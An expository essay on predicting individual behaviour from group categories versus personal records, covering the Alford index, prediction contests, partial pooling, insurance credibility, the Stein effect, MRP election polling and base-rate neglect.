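If two classes are equal in size and the vote splits evenly, class explains a share of the variance in votes equal to the square of the Alford index, written as a proportion. Robert Alford's *Party and Society* (1963) gives average indexes of about 40 points for Britain, 33 for Australia, 16 for the United States and 8 for Canada in the decade from 1952.

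| Country | Alford index | Variance in the vote explained | Accuracy of guessing from class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 40 | 16% | 70% |
| Australia | 33 | 11% | 66.5% |
| United States | 16 | 2.6% | 58% |
| Canada | 8 | 0.6% | 54% |

The last two columns are approximations, since real classes differ in size. Still, even when observers thought of class as the basis of British politics, it explained less than a fifth of the variance in the vote. The link between class and vote was therefore already fairly modest before it declined.

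### Inferring the group from people's tastes

Some research on tastes seems to point the other way. *Coming Apart?* (Bertrand and Kamenica, 2023) measures the cultural distance between two groups by how accurately an algorithm can tell which group a person belongs to from their media habits, purchases, use of time or social attitudes. In 2016, knowing whether someone owned an iPhone was enough to tell people in the top quarter of income from those in the bottom quarter about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of these distances have stayed roughly constant for decades, although liberals and conservatives have moved apart in their social attitudes.

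Tastes predict income better than income predicts tastes, because the algorithm can combine many weak clues about one person, while a marketer who knows only the person's group has one weak clue about each choice. Suppose there are 100 products, and that 55% of one group and 45% of the other buy each of them, independently. Counting how many of the 100 a person buys identifies the group about 84% of the time, and with 400 such products it would be about 98%. Knowing the group predicts any one purchase with only 55% accuracy and explains 1% of its variance. Real tastes overlap, since people who buy one expensive cheese tend to buy another, so accuracy rises more slowly as products are added, but purchases together still predict the group better than the group predicts any one purchase.

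It can appear even with a single product if few people own it. With equal numbers of rich and poor people, guessing income from one possession is right 69% of the time only when the two groups' ownership rates differ by 38 percentage points. If the rates were 45% and 7%, the best guess for both groups would be that a person does not own the product. That guess would be right 74% of the time, and knowing the person's income would not make it more accurate. If the rates were 60% and 22%, knowing income would raise accuracy from 59% to 69%.

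### Life outcomes

More information about each person does not necessarily improve on the modest predictions that groups allow. The strongest evidence for this comes from two contests to predict what happens in people's lives.

In the Fragile Families Challenge, Salganik and colleagues used a study of children born in large American cities around 2000. From the children's birth to age nine, researchers had interviewed them, their parents and their teachers, tested them and visited their homes. Teams received these data for 4,242 families, along with outcomes at age 15 for half of them, and had to predict the outcomes of other families. The six outcomes were the child's grades and grit (perseverance), the family's material hardship and eviction, and whether the main caregiver lost a job or took part in job training. Predictions reached an R² of about 0.2 only for grades and hardship.

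The four-variable benchmark, which beat many of the entries, combined three categories (the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education) with one measure particular to each family, the outcome's earlier value at age nine. The contest therefore shows that thousands of further variables add little to these four, but not how well the three categories would have done alone.

Better algorithms would probably not have changed the result. The teams used very different methods, but even the two entries that differed most were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth, and combining entries did not substantially improve the predictions. The size of the error depended much more on the family than on the method. All the teams did badly on children with unusually high or low grades and on families that were evicted. Researchers had by then published more than 750 articles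 using these data. Salganik and colleagues suggest several ways to reconcile that with the poor predictions, one being that research can correctly describe differences between groups without being able to predict any individual. The odds ratios for the 2024 vote are another example of this.

A more serious objection is that there were too few families. The teams had about six variables for every family whose outcome they knew, which makes it hard to learn which variables matter. The outcomes were also measured six years after the last data was collected, at age nine, which left plenty of time for later events that the data could not include.

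Sivak and colleagues' Dutch contest to predict births removed the first of these limits. It used population registers covering about 5.9 million people, with records on income, education, housing and family going back to the mid-1990s, and teams could fit their models to about four million people. A parallel contest used a survey with known outcomes for only 1,382 people, 395 of whom the organisers held out for testing. In total, 147 researchers took part.

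| Model | F1, registers | F1, survey |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, partner, education, number of children and age of the youngest | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| One question on whether and when the person intends to have a child | not available | 0.64 |
| Best entry | 0.59 | 0.76 |

Individual data clearly helped here, but the size of the gap is somewhat misleading because the demographic model predicted a birth only when its estimated probability was above 50%, whereas several teams chose the cut-off that maximised their F1 score.

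Most of the gain in the survey came from a single question about the person's intention. Only 38% of the survey entries beat a model that used stated intention alone, and two of the models did much worse when the organisers refitted them without the intention questions. The remaining variables, which covered health, personality, values and relationships, could not make up for the loss. The registers contain no question about intention, which probably explains why millions of records did not beat a small survey. When the organisers applied both winning models to the same people, the register model had the larger squared error.

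Adding more people also helped little beyond about 100,000 for the register model and about 1,000 for the survey model. But the register model's F1 fell from 0.59 to 0.50 when the organisers fitted it to a sample as small as the survey's. Two newer methods, a fine-tuned language model and a transformer (the type of neural network behind such language models) trained on life histories, both scored 0.57, slightly below the winning model, a more conventional combination of decision trees. The five best register models all missed the same 21% of people who had a child.

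The remaining error could come from missing information or from chance, and for births the two can be roughly separated. Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which age, partnership and intentions fully determine who tries for a child, and the rest depends on biology. Couples who want a child may take one month or thirty to conceive, some pregnancies end in miscarriage, and contraception sometimes fails. A model with full information about everything except these chance events would score between 0.86 and 0.94 on the survey and between 0.88 and 0.96 on the registers, depending on how many births result from failed contraception.

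This ceiling is probably too high, because the simulation assumes that nobody changes their mind or separates during the three years. Even so, the best survey entry fell well short of it, at 0.76. When that entry predicted a birth, it was right 91% of the time, but it found only 66% of those who became parents. To reach the ceiling, it would have to find at least 83% with no loss of precision, and all rounds of the survey contest together had raised the figure by eight points. Some of the missing information may be in other records. When the organisers fed the register model's predictions into the survey model, its score rose from 0.63 to 0.68 on the people for whom both were available.

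## Predicting from a person's own past behaviour

Most people have only a few children, so even complete registers hold few earlier births from which to judge one person's chances of having a child. By contrast, people shop, commute and drink hundreds of times, so a record of those occasions gives a forecaster many past examples of the behaviour to be predicted.

A person's past behaviour helps predict what they will do next because people's tendencies are fairly stable. In the made-up shop, each trip gives some evidence of a customer's personal rate, but her purchases also vary by chance. A customer who buys the own brand on 60% of her trips has only about a one-in-three chance of buying it on exactly three of the next five, and a 9% chance of buying it once or not at all.

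### When a record beats the category average

The shop can estimate a customer's rate as the share of her trips on which she bought its own brand. If her true rate is p, this share has a variance of p(1 − p)/n over n independent trips. Across the customers in a group, p(1 − p) averages 0.20, which is the chance variance in the earlier table, so the expected squared error of the estimate is 0.20/n.

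If the shop uses the group average instead, its error for each customer is the difference between her rate and that average, so the expected squared error is the within-group variance, 0.04, however many trips she has made. The expected squared error from using her own record, 0.20/n, equals 0.04 when n = 5. The group average is therefore the better estimate of a customer's rate when she has made fewer than five trips, and her own record is better when she has made more than five.

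| Trips on record | Squared error of her own average | Squared error of the group average | Accuracy of predicting her more frequent choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 60% |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 64% |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 67% |

The same reasoning gives a general rule:

break-even n = σ² / τ²

Here σ² is the chance variance of one observation, and τ² is the within-category variance of people's stable tendencies. The record has to be longer when the behaviour is noisier, and can be shorter when members of the category differ more. When rates follow a Beta distribution, the break-even point is the sum of the distribution's two parameters, which is 3 + 2 = 5 for group A.

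The number of trips needed for a customer's own average to predict as well as the group's depends heavily on how much rates vary within the group. If the rates in group A had a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 0.20, it would take 95 trips. If the standard deviation were 0.40, a single trip would be enough. Better categories increase the number of trips needed. Splitting group A into halves with average rates of 0.70 and 0.50 lowers the within-category variance to 0.03, and the customer's own average then becomes the better predictor after seven trips.

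The break-even point also depends on how predictions are scored, as the last column of the table shows. A shop that only has to guess what a customer will buy next can predict whatever she has bought more often so far (and the group's usual choice if there is a tie). After one trip, this guess is right 60% of the time, the same as the category model, although the squared error of her estimated rate is five times as large. One purchase gives an estimated rate of 0% or 100%, which is a very poor probability but still adequate for guessing her next purchase. After 20 trips, accuracy is close to the 68.75% the shop could reach if it knew every customer's rate exactly.

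*Hierarchical Bayesian Models*, a chapter of an online textbook, recommends the same comparison to researchers deciding whether to fit a model to each participant or one model to all of them together. It advises measuring how noisy each person's responses are, then how much people differ. The chapter also combines each person's record with the group average, using the two variances to set the weights. This usually works better than choosing one or the other.

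### What makes a record misleading

The rule assumes that the customer's tendency stays the same. Suppose instead that her circumstances change, because she has moved house or lost her job. Across the whole group the average and the spread of rates are as before, but customers' new rates have a correlation of only ρ with their old ones. The average squared gap between a customer's old and new rates is then 2τ²(1 − ρ), and the shop has to add this to the error of the record. The break-even point becomes

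n = (σ² / τ²) / (2ρ − 1)

With a correlation of 0.75, a customer needs ten trips instead of five. With a correlation of 0.5 or less, her own average never beats the group's, because a longer record only measures her old rate more precisely. (A forecaster who pulls the record towards the group average can still get some use out of it.)

The formula also covers predictions about a new kind of choice. A shop that knows how often someone buys own-brand pasta may want to predict whether she will buy own-brand baby food. Here ρ is the correlation between the two tendencies, and it may be low even if neither tendency has changed.

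Rare events are hard to predict from a person's own record, because most people's records contain none and so hardly distinguish one person from another. If customers return an item on 1% of trips on average, with a standard deviation of one percentage point between customers, the break-even point is 98 trips. Even a customer who returns items twice as often as average has a 14% chance of making 98 trips without a return.

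A person's past data can also look more predictive than they are if a model is fitted and tested on observations from the same days. *Monitoring and Prediction of Mood in Elderly People during Daily Life Activities* (2026) fitted a separate model to each participant's data. When the model was fitted to a random three quarters of the data and tested on the rest, accuracy reached 90% for the participant whose mood was easiest to classify. When a complete day was held out instead, accuracy fell below 40%. Observations from the same day resemble one another, so the random split probably put near-copies of the test cases in the data used for fitting. A model meant to predict future days should therefore be tested on days that were not used to fit it.

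### Six days of movement in Shenzhen

*What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* makes an unusually direct comparison between records of past movements and demographic categories, because it uses both for the same people. The researchers linked seven days of phone location data from March 2024 for 5,000 residents of Shenzhen to each person's age band, gender, occupation and income level.

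The task is to predict, from 2 p.m. on the Monday that ended the week, the next place where the person will stop for at least ten minutes that afternoon. OpenAI's language model GPT-5.5 ranks 100 candidate places, given in random order, one of which is correct. Top-1 accuracy is the share of people for whom it ranks the correct place first, and random guessing would score 1%.

The researchers used a paired design. For each of 1,000 people, they gave the model the same prompt with and without three lines stating the person's demographic attributes. Because the person, the history and the candidates were the same in both prompts, differences between people could not distort the comparison. They repeated this with different amounts of history.

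| Earlier days of history | Accuracy without attributes | Accuracy with attributes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% | 5.2% |
| 1 | 7.1% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 10.7% | 10.6% |
| 6 | 18.5% | 19.0% |

Six days of history more than tripled accuracy, while the attributes made no detectable difference with any length of history. With six days, adding the attributes corrected 32 wrong answers and made 27 right answers wrong, a difference that chance alone could produce. The first row still includes where the person had been earlier that day, but attributes did not help even when the model knew only the person's current location (see the first section).

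The attributes still changed the model's first choice for 28% of people. In the shuffling test from the first section, which covered 800 people, accuracy was 20.4% with the correct attributes and 15.0% with someone else's. This 5.4-point loss seems to come from how a language model uses such descriptions, because a conventional prediction model that the researchers trained on the same task did about equally well with correct and swapped attributes (33.8% and 34.0%) and slightly better with none (34.8%).

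Two clerks of the same age and income usually live and work in different places, so destinations vary enormously within a category. This probably explains why a few days of history predict destinations so much better than these attributes do. About 55% of the afternoon destinations were places the person had already visited that week. For those, picking the candidate the person had visited most often was right 55% of the time, while the language model was right 33% of the time. For places new to the person, the language model was right 0.4% of the time, worse than guessing.

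The accuracy figures depend heavily on how the researchers chose the 99 wrong candidates. They took the places nearest to the person's current location, so the true destination was the farthest of the 100 in 62% of lists. Always picking the farthest place would therefore have beaten every model in the study. When the researchers drew the wrong candidates from popular places instead, GPT-5.5's accuracy on the same 300 people rose from 21.7% to 64.3%. The paired comparison is less affected by this choice than the accuracy figures are, because both prompts contain the same list. Still, all the tests of attributes used the lists of nearby places, and other lists could produce different results.

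The data also cover only one city and one week, and leave out anyone who stayed put that afternoon. The four attributes are coarse, and details such as household composition or owning a car might predict behaviour better. Smaller replications with GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found no detectable gain either, but their margins of error allow for a gain of three or four points.

The researchers also tried to predict people's attributes from their movements. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the attribute than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.71 for above-median income and between 0.54 and 0.56 for gender, age and white-collar work. As with media habits and purchases, behaviour predicts income better than income predicts behaviour.

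### Models fitted to one person and models fitted to everyone

Psychologists can collect much longer records by asking people several times a day how they feel and what they are doing. These records let them compare a **person-specific model**, which learns from one person's data alone, with a **pooled model**, which learns from everyone's data together.

A pooled model can predict from individual data rather than categories. If it uses how strongly someone craves a drink this afternoon, its predictions differ from person to person and hour to hour. But it assumes that a given level of craving has the same effect on everyone, whereas a person-specific model can learn that craving leads one person to drink and barely affects another.

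Person-specific models sometimes clearly outperform models that pool data across people. In *Personalized mood prediction from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones*, person-specific models predicted future mood significantly better than chance for 79.0% of 143 people, compared with 58.7% for a pooled model. Among the people whose mood each type of model could predict, the person-specific models typically explained 47% of the variance and the pooled model 24%.

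The opposite happened in a study of 120 women with bulimia, alcohol use disorder or both. Leenaerts, Soyster and colleagues (2024), in *Person-specific and pooled prediction models for binge eating*, asked the patients about their moods, cravings, company and behaviour eight times a day, three days a week, in seven three-week periods spread over a year. They built models to predict what a patient would report at the next assessment.

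| Behaviour | Median AUC, person-specific | Median AUC, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Binge eating | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Any alcohol use | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Binge drinking | 0.85 | 0.93 |

One reason is probably the amount of data. A patient who answered every question would have supplied 504 assessments, but the person-specific models typically had 96 to 98 predictors to choose from, and a single patient may binge on only a few of those occasions. Pooling patients' data gives a model more examples. It also does little harm if the behaviour has similar causes in different people, and craving and time of day were among the most important predictors for all three behaviours. Rozet, Kronish and colleagues (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Derive Just-In-Time and Personalized Predictors of Stress*, describe the same trade-off, in which models of one person may predict that person better, but collecting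 the data for them takes longer.

A pooled model's score can be misleading when researchers calculate it across everybody. If some people are usually sad and others usually cheerful, a model that only tells them apart will score well without predicting when anyone's mood will change. *Using Natural Language Processing to Track Negative Emotions in the Daily Lives* reports that pooled models using adolescents' own language explained between 11% and 38% of the variance in negative emotions. When the researchers scored each adolescent separately, performance fell significantly and varied widely between adolescents.

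*Digital phenotyping of affect and stress in emerging adults* makes the same point with phone sensor data. Pooled models beat the overall average when tested on people whose data the researchers had used to fit them, but the relationships did not carry over to new people. Including a label for the participant behind each observation gave the best balance of accuracy and stability, and that label accounted for most of the predictive power. The label lets a model learn each person's usual level, much as the shop does by averaging a customer's trips. Much of the benefit of individual data for predicting mood and stress may therefore come from knowing a person's own average.

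### Choices between gambles

Risky choices should suit person-specific models, since economists and psychologists often treat tolerance for risk as a stable trait. Scheibehenne and Pachur (2014) tested this in *Using Bayesian hierarchical parameter estimation to assess the generalizability of cognitive models*, with data from 64 people. Each person chose between pairs of lotteries 138 times, then did so again a week later with a partly different set of lotteries. They fitted two models of risky choice to the first session and used them to predict the second.

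One of the models describes each person by four numbers, including how sensitive they are to amounts of money and to probabilities. Scheibehenne and Pachur scored it by deviance, which heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. Lower is better, and guessing would score 191. The model scored 149 with numbers fitted to each person's own first session and 151 with a single set describing the average participant. A person's own 138 choices were therefore barely more useful than a good description of the group, perhaps because the lotteries themselves determined most choices and the differences between people were smaller than the noise in their answers.

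The description of the group did have to be good. When the researchers averaged the numbers fitted to each participant, the score was 209, worse than guessing, because some participants' extreme estimates made the averaged predictions overconfident. These predictions were still right more often, by 4.5 percentage points, on a measure that penalises overconfidence less, so which method did better again depended on the choice of score.

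The length of each person's record mattered, as the break-even rule would suggest. When Scheibehenne and Pachur kept only 14 of each person's 138 choices, estimates that also used the other participants' choices predicted the second session about four points better than estimates from the person's choices alone. With all 138, the two methods were about equally good on the same measure.

Murphy and ten Brincke (2018) explain in *Hierarchical Maximum Likelihood Parameter Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory* that a single person's choices can be a weak guide because several quite different descriptions of their attitude to risk may fit those choices almost equally well, and the best-fitting one may reflect noise. Information about the population helps to decide between them, and Murphy and ten Brincke found that using it made the individual estimates considerably more reliable.

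### Relations that hold across people but not within a person

Pooled models can also predict poorly when a relationship between people differs from the relationship within each person. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, borrow an example from typing. People who type fast make fewer mistakes than people who type slowly, because they have had more practice, but any one typist makes more mistakes when she speeds up. Predicting which typist will make the most mistakes requires the relationship across people, while predicting when a particular typist will make them requires the relationship within her.

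Fisher and colleagues reanalysed six studies that had measured the same people many times. In one of them, 78 adults, 43 of whom had an anxiety disorder or depression, rated their feelings four times a day for about a month. The researchers calculated each correlation across the 78 people, once for each of many moments, and then over time for each person separately.

| Pair of feelings or behaviours | Average correlation across people | Average correlation within a person |
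|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood and loss of pleasure | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Depressed mood and worry | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Fear and avoiding activities | 0.46 | 0.23 |

Worry explains half of the variance in depressed mood across people, but 16% within a typical person. Robinson found a similar gap for literacy between the correlation across areas and the correlation across individuals. Here the gap is between the correlation across people and the correlation across moments in one person's life. People who generally worry a lot also tend to be more depressed, which raises the correlation across people even if the two feelings rise and fall together only loosely from day to day.

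Averages also hide how much people differ. The correlation between worry and depressed mood ranged from −0.11 in one person to 0.89 in another. According to *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry*, people with mood disorders have higher average levels of the stress hormone cortisol, but a study that followed 30 individuals found that the link between mood and cortisol varied greatly from person to person.

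The two averages were close in four of the nine comparisons that Fisher and colleagues made, including most of those between positive and negative mood. Their more alarming claim is that correlations vary two to four times as much between individuals as between groups. But this ratio compares unlike things, because the group figure measures how much a correlation among the same people changes from one moment to another, and averaging over dozens of people keeps that change small.

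Even so, the spread between individuals is mostly genuine. For worry and depressed mood, its standard deviation was about 0.21 after the researchers removed each rating's tendency to resemble the previous one. With around 130 ratings per person, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.08.

Fisher and colleagues conclude that group findings apply to individuals only if the process is ergodic, meaning it works the same way for everyone and does not change over time. Adolf and Fried (2019), in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, reply that this is too strict, because group findings can still apply to individuals once researchers account for what makes people differ or how they change. In a drug trial, for example, random assignment balances out the differences between patients, so the result can describe the effect on the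 average person.

Their reply matters for prediction because it means a pooled model can be repaired. A model of typing errors that includes each typist's usual speed and her current speed can estimate the two relationships separately. This requires several observations of each typist, which a survey that questions everybody once does not provide.

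## Combining category averages with individual records

A forecaster who has a person's record does not have to throw away the category average. Each contains information that the other lacks, and a weighted average of the two usually predicts better than either alone. Statisticians call this **partial pooling**, because each person's estimate draws partly on data pooled from everyone in the category:

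estimate = w × own average + (1 − w) × category average

### Choosing the weight

The estimate can be wrong for two reasons. In the made-up shop, luck moves a customer's own average away from her true rate, with an expected squared error of σ²/n after n trips. Her true rate also differs from the group's average, by an expected squared distance of τ². Her luck on particular trips has nothing to do with how unusual she is, so the two errors are uncorrelated, and the expected squared error of the weighted average is

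w² × σ²/n + (1 − w)² × τ²

This is smallest when

w = n / (n + k), with k = σ² / τ²

and the error is then σ²/(n + k). The constant k is the same number as the break-even point, so in the shop it is 0.20/0.04 = 5.

Suppose a customer in group A bought the own brand on one of five trips. Her own average is 0.20 and her group's is 0.60. After five trips the two averages get equal weight, so the estimate is 0.40. Treating the group average as five imaginary earlier trips, three of them with an own-brand purchase, gives the same answer, because adding her five real trips makes four purchases in ten. The combined estimate has an expected squared error of 0.02, half that of either average alone.

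| Trips on record | Weight on her own record | Weight on the category | Squared error, own average | Squared error, category average | Squared error, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 83% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.033 |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| 20 | 80% | 20% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.008 |

A customer's category affects the estimate less as their purchase record grows. A group B customer who also bought the store's own brand once in five trips gets an estimate of 0.30, so the two customers' estimates still differ by ten points despite their identical records. The gap was 20 points before their first trip, and it shrinks to four points after 20 trips with identical purchases and to about one point after 100.

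Rossi and Allenby (2003), in *Bayesian Statistics and Marketing*, note that panels of household purchases rarely contain more than 20 observations per household in a product category, which is one reason marketing researchers like hierarchical models, the general family that includes partial pooling.

In this shop, partial pooling improves only the probability estimates. Group A's imaginary trips favour the own brand by only one purchase, so the combined estimate never changes the best guess about a customer's next choice, except to break a tie, and accuracy does not improve. Partial pooling is worth more to a business that bases its prices on the probabilities themselves, such as an insurer.

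### Class rates and claims records in insurance

Actuaries traditionally sorted policyholders into classes and charged everyone in a class the same rate. When the members of a class were not alike, or the class was too small to have a reliable average, insurers adjusted each premium as claims came in. *Experience rating and credibility* (Bühlmann, 1969) describes the Swiss car tariff of 1963, which set a basic premium mainly from the car's horsepower and then placed the driver on a scale of 22 grades. New owners started at grade 9, moved up three grades for each accident and came down one for each year without an accident.

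American actuaries used a more explicit rule. They took a weighted average of the existing rate and the policyholder's own claims experience, and called the weight on the latter its credibility. The rule worked well in practice, but for a long time nobody could justify it in general. The Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann did so in a conference report, *Experience Rating and Credibility* (1965), by showing that the weight n/(n + k) gives the smallest expected squared error of any weighted average. His result holds for any distribution of claims, as long as a driver's claims are independent from year to year and the driver's underlying risk stays the same.

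Bühlmann's second justification, suggested to him by Paul Thyrion, is that policyholders with the same claims record should together pay enough in premiums to cover their claims. The shop's estimates are likewise correct on average for customers in the same group with the same purchase record. Group A customers who bought the own brand on one of five trips have an average true rate of 0.40, which matches their forecast.

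Claims are much rarer than shopping trips, so a driver's claims record gains credibility slowly. Suppose the drivers in one class average 0.10 claims a year, and their personal rates have a standard deviation of 0.05. If claims occur at random, the chance variance of one year's count is also about 0.10, so a driver's own record needs 0.10/0.05², or 40, years to get as much weight as the class average. Ten years without a claim get a weight of only 20% and lower a driver's expected rate from 0.10 to 0.08.

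Telematics devices and phone apps now let insurers record how far, when and how a person drives, which they can observe far more often than claims. In *Balancing Risk Assessment and Social Fairness*, Boucher and Pigeon (2024) tested whether such data can replace attributes like age and sex. They used 100,000 artificial policies modelled on those of a large Canadian insurer, then repeated the main tests on the insurer's real data. They predicted claims from driving data and uncontroversial attributes such as the age of the car, then checked whether five sensitive attributes could explain the remaining errors.

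Age had been one of the most important predictors but lost most of its value once the model had the driving data. Sex and marital status also became less useful, but they had mattered little to begin with. Credit score and territory were harder to replace, since their importance fell sharply in the artificial data but much less in the real data. Age may predict claims mainly because it predicts how people drive, whereas credit score may reflect something that mileage and braking do not.

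Earlier studies reviewed by Boucher and Pigeon had similar findings about sex but disagreed about whether driving data can replace all the traditional risk factors. Verbelen, Antonio and Claeskens found in 2018 that driving data made sex redundant. Gao, Wang and Wüthrich found in 2022 that the best predictions needed both driving data and traditional risk factors. In the same year, Duval, Boucher and Pigeon found that driving data beyond about three months or 4,000 kilometres did not improve predictions of claims.

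The evidence has two weaknesses. First, only 10% to 15% of the Canadian insurer's customers had chosen the telematics option, and the discounts attracted an unusually high proportion of risky drivers. Second, *Data Mining of Telematics Data* (2023), a study of a large European insurer, measured driving during the same period as the claims. This shows the relationship more clearly, but an insurer sets the premium before that period starts, so it must assume that past driving is a good guide to future driving.

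### Eighteen baseball players

Statisticians arrived at much the same formula without considering categories. In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein proved a result about estimating several averages from noisy data. With four or more averages, pulling each observed average towards their common mean gives a smaller expected total squared error than leaving them unchanged, whatever the true averages are. The proof assumes normally distributed errors with a known, equal variance. This **Stein effect** surprised statisticians because it holds even when the quantities are unrelated, although the gain is then often tiny.

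Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, showed that the gain can be large. They took 18 baseball players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season, and predicted each player's batting average (hits divided by attempts) for the rest of the season. The weight on a player's own early average was

w = 1 − (N − 3)/S

where N is the number of players and S is the sum of squared distances between the players' averages and the group mean, measured in units of chance variance. If the players had all been equally good, S would have been about 17. It was about 19, so most of the early differences looked like luck, and the weight came out at only 0.21. That corresponds to a k of roughly 170 attempts.

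| Prediction for the rest of the season | Total squared error, 18 players |
|---|---|
| Each player's own early average | 0.075 |
| The mean of all the early averages, for everybody | 0.024 |
| Stein's weighted average | 0.022 |

On the transformed scale that Efron and Morris used, Stein's method cut the total error by 71%, from 17.56 with the players' own averages to 5.01. Its predictions were closer for 15 of the 18 players. But the middle row of the table, which can be calculated from Efron and Morris's data, shows that most of the improvement came from using the group mean. Each player had only 45 attempts on record, well below the break-even point of about 170, so individual records could add only a little.

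### When the weighted average misleads

The Stein effect guarantees a smaller total error, but estimates for some individuals can be less accurate. *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression*, a textbook chapter, simulated 1,000 early baseball seasons of 90 attempts per player, treating the players' later averages as their true ability. The James–Stein method reduced total squared error by 39% compared with using each player's own average, but it did worse for four players, the two best and the two worst hitters. For Roberto Clemente, the best hitter, the typical error rose from 0.049 to 0.077.

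The same trade-off applies to the shop's customers. After five trips, the weighted average is expected to be more accurate than the customer's own record for about 85% of group A. The rest have rates below about 0.26 or above about 0.86, and the weighted average pulls their estimates too far towards 0.60. A customer who buys the own brand on 10% of trips would get an estimate of 0.35 on average.

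Efron and Morris tried limiting how far each estimate could move from the player's own average toward the group average. This raised the prediction for Clemente from 0.290 to 0.334, closer to his later average of 0.346, and slightly reduced the total error. A stricter limit increased the total error.

A better remedy is to decide who is comparable before looking at the record in question, and to pool only those people. Clemente had led the league in batting over several previous seasons, so the textbook chapter argues that he should never have been pooled with 17 ordinary hitters. Similarly, a shop that knows some of its customers are employees with a discount on its own brand needs a separate average for them.

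The method also needs both variances, which the shop has to estimate. Bühlmann wrote that nobody had yet addressed this problem for his formula, though Stein's method in effect solves it. The shop can estimate the real variance between customers by subtracting the variance due to chance from the observed variance. After five trips each, the observed purchase shares in group A would have a variance of about 0.08. Chance accounts for 0.20/5, or 0.04, which leaves about 0.04 as the real variance between customers. With few people this estimate is imprecise, as it must have been for the 18 players.

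A rough value of k is enough. After five trips, the shop's squared error would be 0.020 with a k of 5, 0.027 with a k of 20, and 0.029 with a k of 1. All three are well below the 0.04 from either source alone.

Old records are a bigger problem. If customers' present rates have a correlation of only ρ with their old ones, the best weight on the old record becomes ρn/(n + k), which never exceeds ρ however long the record is. With a correlation of 0.5 and 20 trips, the best weight is 0.4 instead of 0.8. A shop that kept using 0.8 would have a squared error of 0.04, the same as if it used the group average, while a weight of 0.4 would give 0.032.

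### From individual answers to election totals

Partial pooling can also improve estimates of totals, where the problem is often a sample that does not resemble the population. The usual method is **multilevel regression with poststratification** (MRP). Researchers divide the population into cells by combining attributes and fit a multilevel regression to the sample. The regression estimates an effect for each state, age band and so on, and pulls effects that rest on few respondents towards the average, so even a nearly empty cell gets a reasonable estimate. They then weight each cell by its size in the population:

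population estimate = Σ Nⱼŷⱼ / Σ Nⱼ

Here ŷⱼ is the estimate for cell j and Nⱼ is the number of people in that cell.

*Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) reports a severe test of this approach, using polls of Xbox users from the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election. About 346,000 people gave 750,000 interviews. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and people under 30 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of the electorate. The unadjusted answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, but Barack Obama won.

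Wang and colleagues surveyed people through a games console, sorted them into 176,256 cells by sex, race, age, education, state, party identification, ideology and 2008 vote, and took the cell sizes from the 2008 exit polls. On the day before the 2012 election, their estimate of Barack Obama's share of the two-party vote was 0.6 percentage points from the result. Across the 50 states and Washington, DC, the average error was 2.5 points and the median 1.8. For single groups such as women or graduates, the estimates typically differed from the 2012 exit poll by 1.5 points. The gap was one point even for women aged 65 and over, who probably seldom use games consoles.

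The Xbox poll's success depended on individual answers about party identification and past vote as well as on demographic categories. The method also assumes that Xbox users vote like other people in the same cell, which is much more plausible when cells are defined partly by past vote.

MRP can't correct an error that runs through the whole sample. Hanretty (2024), in *2024 general election MRP model post-mortem*, examines the model that the pollster Survation used for that year's British election. It forecast 470 seats for Labour, which won 411, and overestimated the party's vote by six percentage points. When Hanretty reweighted the answers to match the true national shares, the model gave Labour about 406 seats. So the main error was in its estimate of national support, and it translated votes into seats fairly well. Even so, its typical error on a party's constituency share was 5.6 points,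 compared with 7.6 for assuming that each party's vote had changed by the same amount everywhere.

The model also showed the familiar weaknesses of partial pooling. It underestimated some parties in their strongest areas and overestimated them in their weakest, and for the Greens and Reform UK this persisted after the reweighting. One of its worst forecasts was for North Shropshire, where a by-election result had differed greatly from the general election result that the model used as its record of past votes.

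The polling company YouGov (2024) did better with a similar model, which correctly predicted the winner in 92% of constituencies and had an average error of 1.4 points on the parties' national vote shares. Its review found that predicting who would vote from demographics alone would have been more accurate than also using people's own statements about how likely they were to vote. Those statements reduced accuracy because the sample contained too many voters and too few people who stayed at home. YouGov also concluded that it should have used finer ethnic categories, separating voters of Indian origin from those of Pakistani or Bangladeshi origin.

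### How people combine the two

People face the same problem whenever they judge a stranger from their group and a few facts about them. The best-known experiment on this is the lawyer–engineer problem in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), by psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Participants read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from 100 descriptions of engineers and lawyers, and estimated the probability that each person described was an engineer. The experimenters told half the participants that 30 of the 100 were engineers, and told the other half that 70 were.

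Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine a sketch with these proportions, known as **base rates**:

odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

Before reading the sketch, the odds that the person is an engineer are 30 to 70 or 70 to 30. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the sketch would be for an engineer than for a lawyer.

| Likelihood ratio of the sketch | Probability of engineer, 30 in 100 | Probability of engineer, 70 in 100 |
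|---|---|---|
| 1 (uninformative) | 30% | 70% |
| 4 | 63% | 90% |
| 20 | 90% | 98% |

As in the shop, the category counts for less as the individual evidence gets stronger. But whatever the sketch contains, the odds that the man is an engineer should be more than five times as high for participants who were told there were 70 engineers than for the other group. Kahneman and Tversky found almost no difference, with average answers of 55% and 50%. Participants did use the base rates when they had no sketch. When they read one with no useful information about the man's profession, they seemed to ignore the base rates, and the typical answer was 50% in both groups.

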